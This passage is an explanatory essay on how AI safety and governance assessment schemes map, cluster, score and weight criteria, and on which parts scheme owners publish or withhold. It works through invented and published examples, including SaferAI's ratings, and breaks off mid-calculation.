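# Proprietary weighting and licensing in AI safety and governance assessment schemes

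## What an assessment scheme computes and what it can keep secret

An AI assessment scheme is a set of criteria and rules for scoring an AI developer, a model, an organisation that uses AI, or a country on safety or governance. The result may be a number out of 100, a letter grade or a pass. Non-profits, academics, commercial testing firms and advisory firms write such schemes and hold the rights in them. The non-profit SaferAI rates the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on the American school scale. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an academic study, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. Commercial firms test and score models, and Artificial Analysis'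 *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such index on 1 December 2026. Advisory firms assess companies that use AI rather than develop it. Gartner's *AI Controls Assessment* measures clients against two public documents, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

The people who act on a score, its relying parties, are seldom the people who made it. AIQA Global (2026), the company behind the AIQ Score, names investors, insurers and corporate boards as its audience. Artificial Analysis has in mind users choosing a model. Campaigners also rely on scores. Wang and colleagues point to an index of telecommunications and technology companies that the organisation Ranking Digital Rights has run since 2015; a study of the 2018 edition found that it gave social movements clear, newsworthy material. Governments may soon rely on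 scores too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress under which a new regulator would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. It also reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given the developers of the most capable models until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

### From evidence to grade

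Most schemes follow the same steps, though not always in the same order. In the invented example here, a scheme rates a developer called Northgate on the criterion (some schemes say "indicator") "an outside auditor reviews the safety framework".

Assessors begin by collecting evidence. Northgate says on its website that an accounting firm reviewed its framework in March. The company names the firm in reply to a questionnaire but has not published the firm's report. The scheme owner has to decide which of this evidence counts. Wang and colleagues accepted only what companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. Under their rule, a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did not publish what it did.

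The criterion comes from mapping, where the owner links the requirements of laws, standards and frameworks to the things the scheme will check. Suppose a statute obliges developers to say whether outsiders examine their frameworks, a code of practice calls for independent review, and Northgate has signed a pledge to seek one. The owner combines all three into one question about audits. This loses the difference between the statute, which requires only a statement, and the code, which calls for the review itself. Wang and colleagues stayed closer to their source by splitting the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. As an example of mapped evidence, a Future of Life Institute (2025) sheet on external testing places a provision against storing evaluators' test data beside Anthropic's statement that its outside evaluators use access with no data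 retention.

The owner then clusters the criteria, putting the audit criterion in a group called "governance" with criteria on whistleblowing, board oversight and incident reporting. Two other groups cover risk assessment and transparency.

Then an assessor scores the criterion, with the help of written guidance. In the invented scheme the guidance has five rungs:

- 0: no outside review
- 1: the developer plans one
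- 2: a named auditor has carried one out
- 3: the developer has published a summary of the findings
- 4: the developer has published the full report, and the auditor has no financial tie to it

Northgate gets a 2, which converts to 50 out of 100.

Weights set how much each score counts. The owner gives the audit 0.4 of the governance group and the three other criteria 0.2 each. If Northgate scores 80 on whistleblowing, 70 on board oversight and 40 on incident reporting, its governance score is

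0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 58.

Aggregation combines the groups by the same arithmetic. With 72 for risk assessment (weight 0.5), 64 for transparency (weight 0.2) and 58 for governance (weight 0.3), the total is

0.5 × 72 + 0.2 × 64 + 0.3 × 58 = 66.2.

The audit therefore carries 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, of the total, and one rung on its scale moves the total by 3 points.

A weighted sum lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which some scheme owners do not want. Defra's *Scoring & Implementation*, the British environment department's guidance for assessing organisations on 17 dimensions, awards a level only to organisations that meet every criterion at that level and all those below it. If the invented scheme worked this way and its top level required a published audit report, Northgate could not reach that level without one, however good its whistleblowing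 policy. Artificial Analysis's index averages the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests with the rate at which it answers harmless ones, giving refusals the greater weight. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused every request would come top.

The last step turns the number into a grade. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index of frontier models with published cut-offs: A from 80, B from 65 to 79, C from 50 to 64, and D below 50. Northgate earns a B by those cut-offs.

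### What the owner can withhold

A relying party usually sees only the grade, such as a B. The method that produces the grade has about ten parts, and the owner can withhold each of them.

| Part of the method | What stays hidden in Northgate's case | What an outsider then cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | That the scheme asks about audits at all | What the grade covers |
| Mapping | The statute, the code and the pledge behind the question | Whether a good score has any bearing on legal compliance |
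| Clusters | That audits sit with whistleblowing under "governance" | What a governance sub-score contains |
| Evidence | The web page and the questionnaire reply | Whether the assessors had their facts right |
| Test items | The prompts that testers put to Northgate's models | Whether a test fits its label |
| Scoring guidance | The five rungs | Why Northgate got a 2 and not a 3 |
| Individual assessors' grades | That one assessor gave a 1 and another a 3 | How much disagreement the average conceals |
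| Weights | 0.4 within the group, 0.3 for the group | How far an audit moves the total |
| Aggregation rule | The weighted sum | Whether other strengths can offset a missing audit |
| Cut-offs | That a B starts at 65 | How near Northgate came to a C |

An owner can publish or withhold each of a scheme's ten parts separately, which in principle allows more than a thousand combinations, and many of these get called "transparent". Wang and colleagues are near the open end. They released the final score for all 480 pairs of company and indicator, a reason and a reference for each, and their search scripts. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, publishes the results and method of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests on such models, but keeps the test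 items private. Gartner names the standards it measures against but calls its way of measuring "proprietary". *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) reports that the AIQ Score's developer promises "no black box". Readers learn very little from the word "transparent" unless they also know which parts in the table the owner has published.

The US government's framework for evaluating advanced models is among the more closed schemes, though only part of it is classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the underlying executive order classifies the process for testing models' cyber capabilities and the threshold that brings a model under the order. The order does not classify the framework as a whole, and observers had expected to read it. But the White House decided that only participating companies would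 see the details, according to three people familiar with the talks cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, then sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

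### Recomputation, rescoring and validity

Disputes over secret methods tend to treat three questions as one: whether an outsider can recompute the published total from the published parts, whether other assessors would award the same scores given the same evidence and criteria, and whether the score measures safety or governance at all. A scheme can do well on any one of these and badly on the rest.

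Anyone with Northgate's criterion scores and weights can recompute the 66.2 with simple arithmetic, and would notice if the owner had printed 68.2. Such errors do happen. Wang and colleagues report how well companies protect their model weights (the learned numbers inside a model, not the weights in a score). Their abstract gives the average as 17%, but the body of the paper gives 22.9%. The paper's company scores support the abstract's figure. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, the maximum is 48 points. Eleven companies scored zero and three scored two points each. The remaining two scored above zero but below those three, so they have one point each. The total is 8 points out of 48, or 16.7%. The error is small and does not affect the paper's argument, but readers can find it only because the paper includes the component scores.

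A correct sum is no evidence that Northgate's audit deserved a 2. A stricter assessor might give it a 1 because nobody outside has seen the review's findings, which would lower the total to 63.2 and the grade from B to C. Rescoring tests for this but, unlike recomputation, requires the evidence and the scoring guidance. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. The paper calls this agreement substantial, which is a little generous. Companies met 53% of the indicators overall, and two scorers who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the pair covered roughly half the distance between chance and perfect agreement. They differed on 117 scores, about seven of the 30 for an average company. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total, and the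 full team discussed each one before fixing a final score. But the two scorers were co-authors who were refining the criteria together as they scored, so strangers working from the written criteria alone might well agree less often.

Validity is the hardest of the three to establish, and a scheme can publish everything and still lack it. In the White House study, the commitment to watermark AI-made audio and images had the highest average score, 92.2%. Fourteen of the 16 companies received full marks, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Anyone can inspect the points and check the sum, but the figure is a poor guide to how well companies watermark. Northgate's audit raises the same concern, because the auditor may have read the framework closely but never asked whether the staff follow it.

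Openness helps readers interpret these scores, up to a point. Because Wang and colleagues gave their reasons, a reader can identify the watermarking points given to companies that don't make such models and leave them out; the average for the eight companies that do is 83.9%. Artificial Analysis states that its index leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. A buyer can therefore see that the "Safety Index" measures whether models refuse certain harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, but must decide on other grounds whether that amounts to safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly notes that the Future of Life Institute's grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

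Publishing an assessment scheme's weights and scoring rubric does not provide evidence that organisations with higher scores go on to do less harm. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built an assessment that examines both an organisation's process for developing an AI system and the outcome. They published the interview questions and the scoring rubric, but state that they do not try to show that a better process causes better outcomes, since that would take long studies across many fields. They rely instead on the widely shared premise that it does, and most governance scores rest on the same premise.

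### The case against secrecy and the case for it

One side holds that nobody should rely on a score that nobody can check. A buyer who sees only Northgate's B has to take every row of the table on trust. Northgate cannot contest a mark it has never seen, and its competitors cannot tell whether the assessors held everyone to the same guidance. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) raises the same problem with the government framework, where the whole process is confidential and customers, smaller developers and researchers struggle to judge whether officials apply the rules consistently. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the framework is unfair because the big companies have read the rules, while the preview largely passed over open-source developers. A coalition from left and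 right wants the framework published. A scheme owner's good reputation does little to reassure people who take this view, since even careful researchers who intended their work to be checked missed the stray 22.9%.

Defenders of secrecy reply that it prevents gaming and helps fund the work. A developer that has the test questions can train its model on them, raising the score without making the model any less dangerous. Gray Swan keeps its items private so that they stay out of training data. Publication can also help attackers. Campus Technology acknowledges that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could guide them, and Wang and colleagues, who want more disclosure, accept that complete openness about how companies protect their model weights could make those weights less secure. Assessment is also expensive. Scoring one set of promises at 16 companies meant reading hundreds of documents,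 and a commercial owner has to repeat such work for each new edition or client. If rivals may copy the criteria, guidance and scoring weights for free, the owner may never recover its costs, and buyers could end up with no score at all. The worry about gaming is most convincing for test items and less so for scoring weights. If Northgate learns that the audit makes up 12% of its total, the obvious way to raise its score is to commission a better audit, which is presumably what the owner wants. Disclosing the weight would still invite gaming if a cheap audit earned the same mark.

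## Mapping and clustering rules into criteria

Northgate's audit criterion began as three sentences, one each from a statute, a code of practice and a pledge. Somebody had to decide that the three belonged together, and a scheme owner may make hundreds of such decisions before awarding any points. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, describe NIST's method for relating cybersecurity and privacy rules to each other, which they expect to work for other kinds of text.

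### Comparing requirements

Mappers first split each source document into single requirements. A clause that requires developers to commission an outside review and publish a summary contains two, and if they stay joined, the mapper has no good way to record that a company meets only one. Requirements can also be split too finely. NIST's catalogue of security controls has 20 families, each with several controls, some of which have further enhancements. Comparing whole families is quick but gives users little information, while comparing every item may take too long to be practical.

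Scarfone and colleagues want the mapper to record, before comparing anything, who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it relates, its direction and how exhaustive it will be. Many mappings lack these notes and mark item A only as "related" to item B, so users have to reread both documents to find out how.

The mapper then takes the requirements in pairs and labels each pair. One of NIST's labelling styles borrows five relations from set theory. Suppose the code of practice says that an outside reviewer must examine the safety framework every year. Other requirements could relate to it in these ways:

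| Relation to the code's requirement | Example | Does a company that meets the code also meet this one? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The framework undergoes external review annually | Yes |
| Subset of | Somebody reviews the framework every year | Yes |
| Superset of | An outside reviewer examines the framework every year and publishes the findings | In part |
| Intersects with | An outside reviewer examines the framework before each major release | In part |
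| No relationship | Staff can report safety concerns anonymously | Impossible to tell |

A label means little without its rationale, which in NIST's method is the wording of the two requirements, their meaning, or the result of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two rules on managing identities and credentials that differ only in word order and in one noun, "users" in one and "individuals" in the other. The rules only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if the two nouns mean the same thing in their own documents. The choice of rationale matters more in Northgate's case. The statute requires only a statement, though its wording overlaps heavily with the code's. Northgate could comply with the statute by stating that it has never had an outside review, so the two requirements have almost nothing in common when compared by result.

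NIST's method produces labelled pairs of requirements, which a scheme owner must then merge into criteria. If two requirements are equal, the owner can keep either one. If one is a subset of the other, the owner can merge it into the wider requirement, but the scheme then needs a way to credit companies that meet only the narrower one. Overlapping requirements, such as the annual review and the review before each major release, are harder to merge. If the common criterion requires both, a company can comply fully with one source and still fail. If it requires only what the two share, an outside review at any time, a company can pass while breaking both rules on timing. The owner can avoid this problem by keeping two criteria, though this makes the list longer.

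Comparing every pair of requirements becomes impractical as the list grows. A list of 831 items, the size of one collection described below, has 344,865 pairs. Owners of large mappings therefore compare each requirement with a central list of common controls and use the results to infer how the laws relate to each other. This saves much work but makes labeling errors more serious.

### When an overlap passes for an equality

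If a mapper records the annual review and the pre-release review as equal, the difference in timing is lost. A relying party who later reads that Northgate "meets" both requirements cannot tell that it met only one. The mistake can also spread, because equality, unlike overlap, carries over from pair to pair. A third rule might require the board to approve the framework before each major release. That rule overlaps with the pre-release review in timing, and the pre-release review overlaps with the annual review in using an outsider, but the annual review and the board's approval share neither feature. If both overlaps are recorded as equalities, software that follows the links will credit Northgate with board approval because an accounting firm carried out the annual review in March.

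Scarfone and colleagues guard against a related error by limiting which labels users can convert automatically into another of NIST's labelling styles, one that records how one item helps to achieve another. Users can convert "equal", "subset of" and "superset of" this way. "Intersects with" shows that two items overlap but not how, so an expert has to look at the pair again.

A mapping that records only whether a document "covers" a risk can lose a lot of information. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses 684 federal documents that a language model had rated on a three-step scale for each of 24 risks: no mention, a brief mention, or detailed measures against the risk. Security weaknesses in AI systems came up in 332 documents (49%), but only 73 (11%) set out measures in detail, a difference that a yes-or-no mapping would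 have hidden.

Automated mapping still involves judgement. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, had five language models compare a British research agenda with nine other policy documents under 15 headings, scoring similarity from 0 to 5. The choice of model changed the results substantially, although all five used the same extracted items and instructions. The models would probably have differed more if each had also split the documents into items itself. Three human experts scored two of the document pairs and mostly gave similar scores, while the models differed from them by one to two points on average. The experts' scores may have been closer together because they had all read the same machine-written summaries. All five models were open-weight and some were small, so a stronger model might come closer to human judgement. Semitsu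 and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote.

### A licensed mapping and an open one

Companies that must follow many laws can get a ready-made mapping from commercial products such as the Unified Compliance Framework. This database holds more than 200,000 "mandates", or individual requirements, from over 800 laws and standards, according to Unified Compliance's *What is the UCF?*. The company's mappers break each document into mandates and sort them by their combinations of noun and verb, according to Unified Compliance's *The Science of Compliance*, so "appoint an auditor" and "pay an auditor" would at first be sorted separately. The mappers then attach each mandate to a Common Control, which represents the same requirement across many laws, and write a new control if none fits. Unified Compliance's *Fresh from the Lab* adds that the process includes calculating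 a percentage for the accuracy of the matches.

The company has patented its method and licenses access. A customer can open a Common Control and read the explanation and sources behind it, which is enough to spot a mandate in the wrong place. The match percentage is less useful for checking because a high figure doesn't show which part of a mandate, such as a deadline, might fall outside the control. Customers can also submit their own documents, which Unified Compliance maps using AI supervised by its experts. An older Unified Compliance page, *UCF Mapper*, offered to let customers do the mapping themselves, but each person needed a $2,295 course in addition to the organisation's licences. A relying party without a licence can read the patents and the company's descriptions, but can't use them to check whether a particular article of a law is under the right control.

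The Secure Controls Framework, which volunteers maintain, covers similar ground and is free under a Creative Commons licence. It has more than 1,500 controls in 34 domains and maps them to over 200 laws and frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. Since 2024 it has used NIST's five relations. According to its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, human experts do all the mapping and rate the strength of each link from 1 to 10. Anyone can look up a requirement in the free PDF, see which control the experts chose and how they labelled the relation, and decide whether they agree. An editable set of spreadsheets costs $25.

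Users can use the labels to test the framework's promise that companies can "implement once and comply everywhere". The promise holds where a law's requirement is equal to the control or a subset of it. Where the requirement is a superset of the control or only intersects with it, a company that has implemented the control must still do more to comply. Users can count how many of a law's requirements fall into these last two groups.

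The reasons behind the labels may be harder to check. NIST advises mappers to document the rationale for every relation and to have other experts review a sample, but the form outsiders use to propose mappings to the Secure Controls Framework makes notes and justification optional. The framework describes its method as "mathematically rigorous", which overstates its rigor. The labels come from set theory, but a person still has to decide whether a clause of the AI Act is a subset of a control or only intersects with it, and whether the link deserves a 6 or a 7. Because justification is optional, someone who disagrees with a score may find no explanation for it.

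### Sorting criteria into groups

People can group criteria by hand from the bottom up, by reading the items and looking for themes, or from the top down, by fitting the items to existing headings. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) used both methods to develop a common set of headings for actions that reduce risks from AI. The paper comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that catalogues these risks and responses to them.

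They took 831 such actions from 13 documents, including the Future of Life Institute's 2024 index, NIST's guidance on generative AI and a vetoed Californian bill. Starting with the actions in four documents, they tried grouping them by stage of risk management, by stage in an AI system's life, by who acts, by the risk at issue, and by whether the action concerns the technology or the people around it. Combining the system's life stages with the split between technology and people accommodated the most actions. The team sorted the actions under this draft, revised it to fit the leftovers and tried it on another document, completing three rounds in all. The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories and holds 815 of the 831 actions; the 16 that did not fit include "safety culture".

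*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025), an earlier web version of the work, records that the team thought other groupings it had considered could also be useful. Some subcategories have unclear boundaries. "Risk management", for example, covers 125 actions as different as hazard analysis and supplier checks, and it overlaps with at least three other subcategories. The team had planned to rely heavily on language models, but the models of mid-2025 missed some actions, merged others and invented a few, so people checked every entry. Several team members also compared their classifications for consistency, but the paper gives no agreement rate.

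An algorithm can group the criteria instead. Commonly, a language model turns each criterion into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The analyst chooses the number of clusters and how to measure the distance between two lists. A method such as k-means then places that many centre points, assigns each criterion to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

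Each of those choices can alter the groups. Suppose each criterion has only two numbers: "hire an outside auditor" is at (3, 1), "publish the audit report" at (6, 2) and "the board discusses the audit" at (5, 4). By straight-line distance, publishing is 2.2 from board discussion and 3.2 from hiring, so it is grouped with board discussion. Cosine distance ignores length and compares only direction. Publishing is at distance 0 from hiring, because they point in the same direction, and 0.06 from board discussion, so it is grouped with hiring. Many embedding models scale every list to the same length, and then the two measures agree on which items are closest. Asking for four clusters instead of three may break up a group that looked natural, and k-means usually starts from random centres, so two runs on the same data can differ.

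Another team can reproduce such clusters only if the owner publishes the exact text of every requirement after splitting, the embedding model and its version, the distance measure, the algorithm and its settings, the number of clusters, the random starting point, and any later manual changes. Publishing the embeddings as well is safer, since a company may withdraw the model that made them. The *Governance Genome Explorer*, an online project that clusters AI governance texts, uses 347 named features instead of embeddings. Readers can browse these features and each cluster's average, which makes it easier to see why two texts are in different clusters.

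When rules are grouped by hand, the equivalent is a coding manual with definitions, instructions for borderline cases and the full list of assignments. A second team that follows the manual will still not get identical groups, so the owner has to measure how closely the two teams' groups match.

### How far coders agree

The MIT project has also sorted laws. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) mapped over 950 documents, mostly American, to lists of risks, industries and other headings. The documents came from an archive kept by the project's partner, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. CSET's summary of the trial gives no agreement figures, and six documents is a small base for classifying over 950.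 By April 2026 the map covered more than 1,000 documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still working on a systematic validation study.

One error in the map shows why published definitions matter. The early results put "governance failure" among the risks that the documents covered most. Under the project's scoring rules, a document counts only if it describes how governance might fail, not if it merely describes committees and procedures. The model misapplied this rule, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* now warns readers not to use the finding. The project has also found that the model tends to record coverage wherever a text uses the language of governance. If the project had published only a ranking of risks, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt that governance failure was among legislators' greatest concerns.

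Two studies that used MIT's list of risks do give figures. *Unmitigated?* (2026) had a model find passages in large companies' documents that acknowledge a risk from AI. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of human coders scored between 0.43 and 0.72, and the model scored between 0.64 and 0.88 against the humans. The humans and the model also coded which of the 24 risks a passage mentioned. Agreement on this task was the number of risks that both coders named, divided by the number that either named. If one coder lists privacy and security and the other lists privacy and misinformation, they score one third. Pairs of humans averaged 0.48 to 0.64, and the model paired with a human averaged 0.51 to 0.76.

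So the model did at least as well as a second person would have. But two careful people still disagreed about a good share of the labels, which suggests that the categories themselves cause much of the difficulty. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) provides similar evidence. Its model matched the MIT team's classification of risks into seven broad domains 83% of the time. One mismatch involved a sentence warning that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The model filed it under misinformation and the MIT team under discrimination, and either seems reasonable. A scheme that puts each criterion in exactly one group has to choose in such cases, and its choices affect the scores.

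### Grouping as hidden weighting

Suppose a scheme has 12 criteria in three clusters, with eight on security, two on whistleblowing and two on incident reporting. Company X averages 80 on security and 20 on each of the others. Company Y averages 40 on security and 80 on each of the others. If every criterion counts equally, X wins:

X: (8 × 80 + 2 × 20 + 2 × 20) / 12 = 60

Y: (8 × 40 + 2 × 80 + 2 × 80) / 12 = 53.3

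If every cluster counts equally, Y wins easily:

X: (80 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 40

Y: (40 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 66.7

An owner could honestly describe either method as "equal weights". The first gives each criterion 8.3% of the total, while the second gives a security criterion 4.2% and a whistleblowing criterion 16.7%. X scores higher only if security as a whole carries more than 60%, as it does under the first method, where eight of the 12 criteria concern security and together carry 66.7%.

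Merging duplicates can change the winner too. Suppose the owner merges four of the security criteria as two pairs of duplicates, leaving six, and both companies' security averages stay the same. Security now carries six tenths of the total, and X and Y tie at 56. After one more merger, Y wins by 57.8 to 53.3, although neither company has changed anything and nobody has edited a weight. A mapper who labels overlaps as equalities can therefore decide a ranking without seeing the scores.

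The MIT collection has the same property on a larger scale. Its four categories hold 248 actions on governance, 101 on technical measures, 295 on operations and 171 on transparency. If each action became a criterion of equal weight, technical measures would make up 12% of the score. If each category had equal weight instead, they would make up 25%, and each technical action would count almost three times as much as an operational one. The way the source documents divide their advice also matters. Two of the 13, from NIST and the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 actions, or 45%, while the Californian bill supplied ten. Saeri and colleagues caution that the number of actions under a heading does not show how important that heading is.

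An owner can give each criterion an explicit weight so that the number of criteria on a topic doesn't determine how much that topic counts toward the overall score. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI do this when they score developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in four groups.

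## Weighting criteria into one score

Weights have no effect until a formula combines the scores, and the choice of formula can change a ranking as much as the weights can. Most schemes use the weighted arithmetic mean. If the scores are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, the total is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

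x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃.

Northgate scores 72 for risk assessment, 64 for transparency and 58 for governance, and these criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose a rival, Eastmoor, scores 90, 95 and 10. It tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results, but nobody there has the authority to stop a dangerous release.

| | Northgate | Eastmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 66.2 | 67.0 |
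| Geometric mean | 65.9 | 47.1 |

Under the arithmetic mean, Eastmoor's testing and openness scores make up for its governance score, and it ranks first. Even with a zero on governance, it would score 64, one point short of a B. Under the geometric mean, a zero on governance would reduce its total to zero.

The formula also affects what a company has reason to improve. If Eastmoor raises its governance score from 10 to 20, its arithmetic total goes up by 3 points, while raising risk assessment from 90 to 100 adds 5. With the geometric mean, the governance increase adds 10.9 points and the risk assessment increase adds 2.5. So a company that wants a better arithmetic score may gain more by improving areas where it is already strong.

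Geometric means work badly when zeros are common, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested a geometric version of their country ranking and softened the penalty for low scores by adding 50 to each group score beforehand and subtracting 50 afterwards. The same adjustment would raise Eastmoor's score from 47.1 to 59.3, removing more than half of the penalty for its weak governance.

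Some owners keep the arithmetic mean and add a safeguard. Mushkani, in *Measuring What Matters*, rates AI developers on how far the people affected by their systems can influence them, and advises buyers to set a minimum score for each of the four groups of criteria as well as for the total. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, report category scores next to the total because a high total can hide a weak result on safety or rights. Adeleke and colleagues penalize governments with documented uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring. The penalty affects 35 countries but is mild. One such use lowers a country's total by 4%, and four or more lower it by 10%.

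### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice. Mushkani gives each group a quarter of the total. Prabhakar and colleagues give each of their five categories a fifth by default, but note that the effect of this choice on the results still needs testing. Equal weights also express a judgement, for example that transparency matters as much as accountability. The Global Index team kept fairness and environmental impact equal because this was simpler and easier to explain. A statistical check had suggested giving less weight to fairness, which largely duplicated other indicators in its group, and more to environmental impact.

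Experts can set the weights instead. In a "budget allocation", each expert distributes 100 points among the criteria, giving more to those that matter more. The first edition of the Global Index used this method, which gave 80% of the score to what governments do and 20% to what everyone else does. Often the people designing a scheme use their own judgement. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scores the documentation of AI models, giving 25% to safety evaluation and 20% to critical risks such as cyberattacks. Its weights go down to half a point for stating a model's release date. All the weights are published, so readers can object, for example, that the results of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) earn one point, the same as naming the organisation that built the model.

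Statistical methods take the weights from the data. Principal component analysis finds the combination of criteria along which the rated organisations differ most. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that such weights are hard to interpret, since they don't depend on which criteria the index is supposed to treat as important. If every developer's planning for a loss of control were equally poor, the method would give that criterion no weight. An index of product market regulation switched from principal component analysis to a simpler method.

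Regression chooses the weights that best predict some outcome. To use it, a safety scheme would need a record of later harm and many more companies to score. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, says regression weights need 15 or 20 observations per variable to do better than equal weights. For SaferAI's 65 criteria, that means at least 975 companies, but only 12 had published a framework to score.

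The owner can also leave the weights to the relying party. An insurer worried about stolen models might put most of the weight on security, and a pension fund might put it on board oversight. This is reasonable because no measurement can settle how much whistleblowing matters compared with testing. However, it produces no common ranking, and a buyer who already prefers one supplier can pick weights that put it first. It also works only if the owner publishes the component scores.

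### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Readers tend to assume that a criterion with a weight of 50% decides half of the result. Suppose a scheme gives equal weight to security and whistleblowing. Companies differ widely on security, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 30 points. On whistleblowing they are all much alike, with a standard deviation of 10. If the two scores are independent of each other, the variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

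0.5² × 30² + 0.5² × 10² = 225 + 25 = 250.

Security accounts for 225 of the 250, or 90%, and whistleblowing for 10%. A company's position in the ranking depends almost entirely on its security score, although the owner can truthfully say that the two criteria have equal weight. To give them equal influence, the owner would have to weight security at 25% and whistleblowing at 75%, or divide each score by its standard deviation before adding them. Putting every criterion on a scale from 0 to 100, as most schemes do, does not solve the problem, because scores can still be close together on one criterion and spread out on another.

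This formula squares the weights, which also distorts the effect of unequal weights. If two independent criteria have the same spread, the one with twice the weight has four times the influence.

Correlation between criteria causes a further mismatch between weight and influence. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration after equalising their spreads. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and are uncorrelated with publications. Teaching then explains 66% of the variation in the total, and publications only 23%. The figures for the three criteria overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. A professor who concentrates on research could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much.

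Paruolo and colleagues measure a variable's influence as the share of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if that variable stopped varying. They applied the measure to six published indices and found that weights rarely matched influence. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the influence. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four variables weights from 11% to 33%, yet their influence was nearly equal because rich countries also tend to have long lives, high literacy and high enrolment. In such cases, the weights are "little more than cosmetic". For most of the indices, no set of positive weights would have given the variables the importance the developers intended.

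A rated organisation can still use the stated weight to plan, because it sets how many points each improvement adds. Northgate gains 3 points for each rung on the audit scale, however its rivals perform. But a criterion's influence on the ranking depends on which other companies are in the sample, and can change when the scheme's owner adds one company with terrible security. Someone comparing companies therefore needs all the scores as well as the weights to find out what drives the ranking.

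### Reworking SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's study of company safety frameworks provides enough data to try this out. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. For all 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published the score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. They also published the weights. Their method section explains these only in general terms, as the team's own assessment of how important each criterion is. The four dimensions count equally. Totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and these were the five highest:

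| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |

The dimensions have equal weight but don't affect the total equally. Governance scores range from 7 to 49 across the 12 companies, while scores for analysis and evaluation range only from 5 to 28. If the variance of the total is divided according to how closely each dimension varies with it, governance and risk treatment account for about 31% each, risk identification for 20%, and analysis and evaluation for 17%.

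Anthropic's lead of one point comes entirely from governance and risk treatment. Suppose governance has a weight of g and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Anthropic averages 29.33 on those three and OpenAI 32.67, so Anthropic is ahead only if

49g + 29.33(1 − g) > 35g + 32.67(1 − g).

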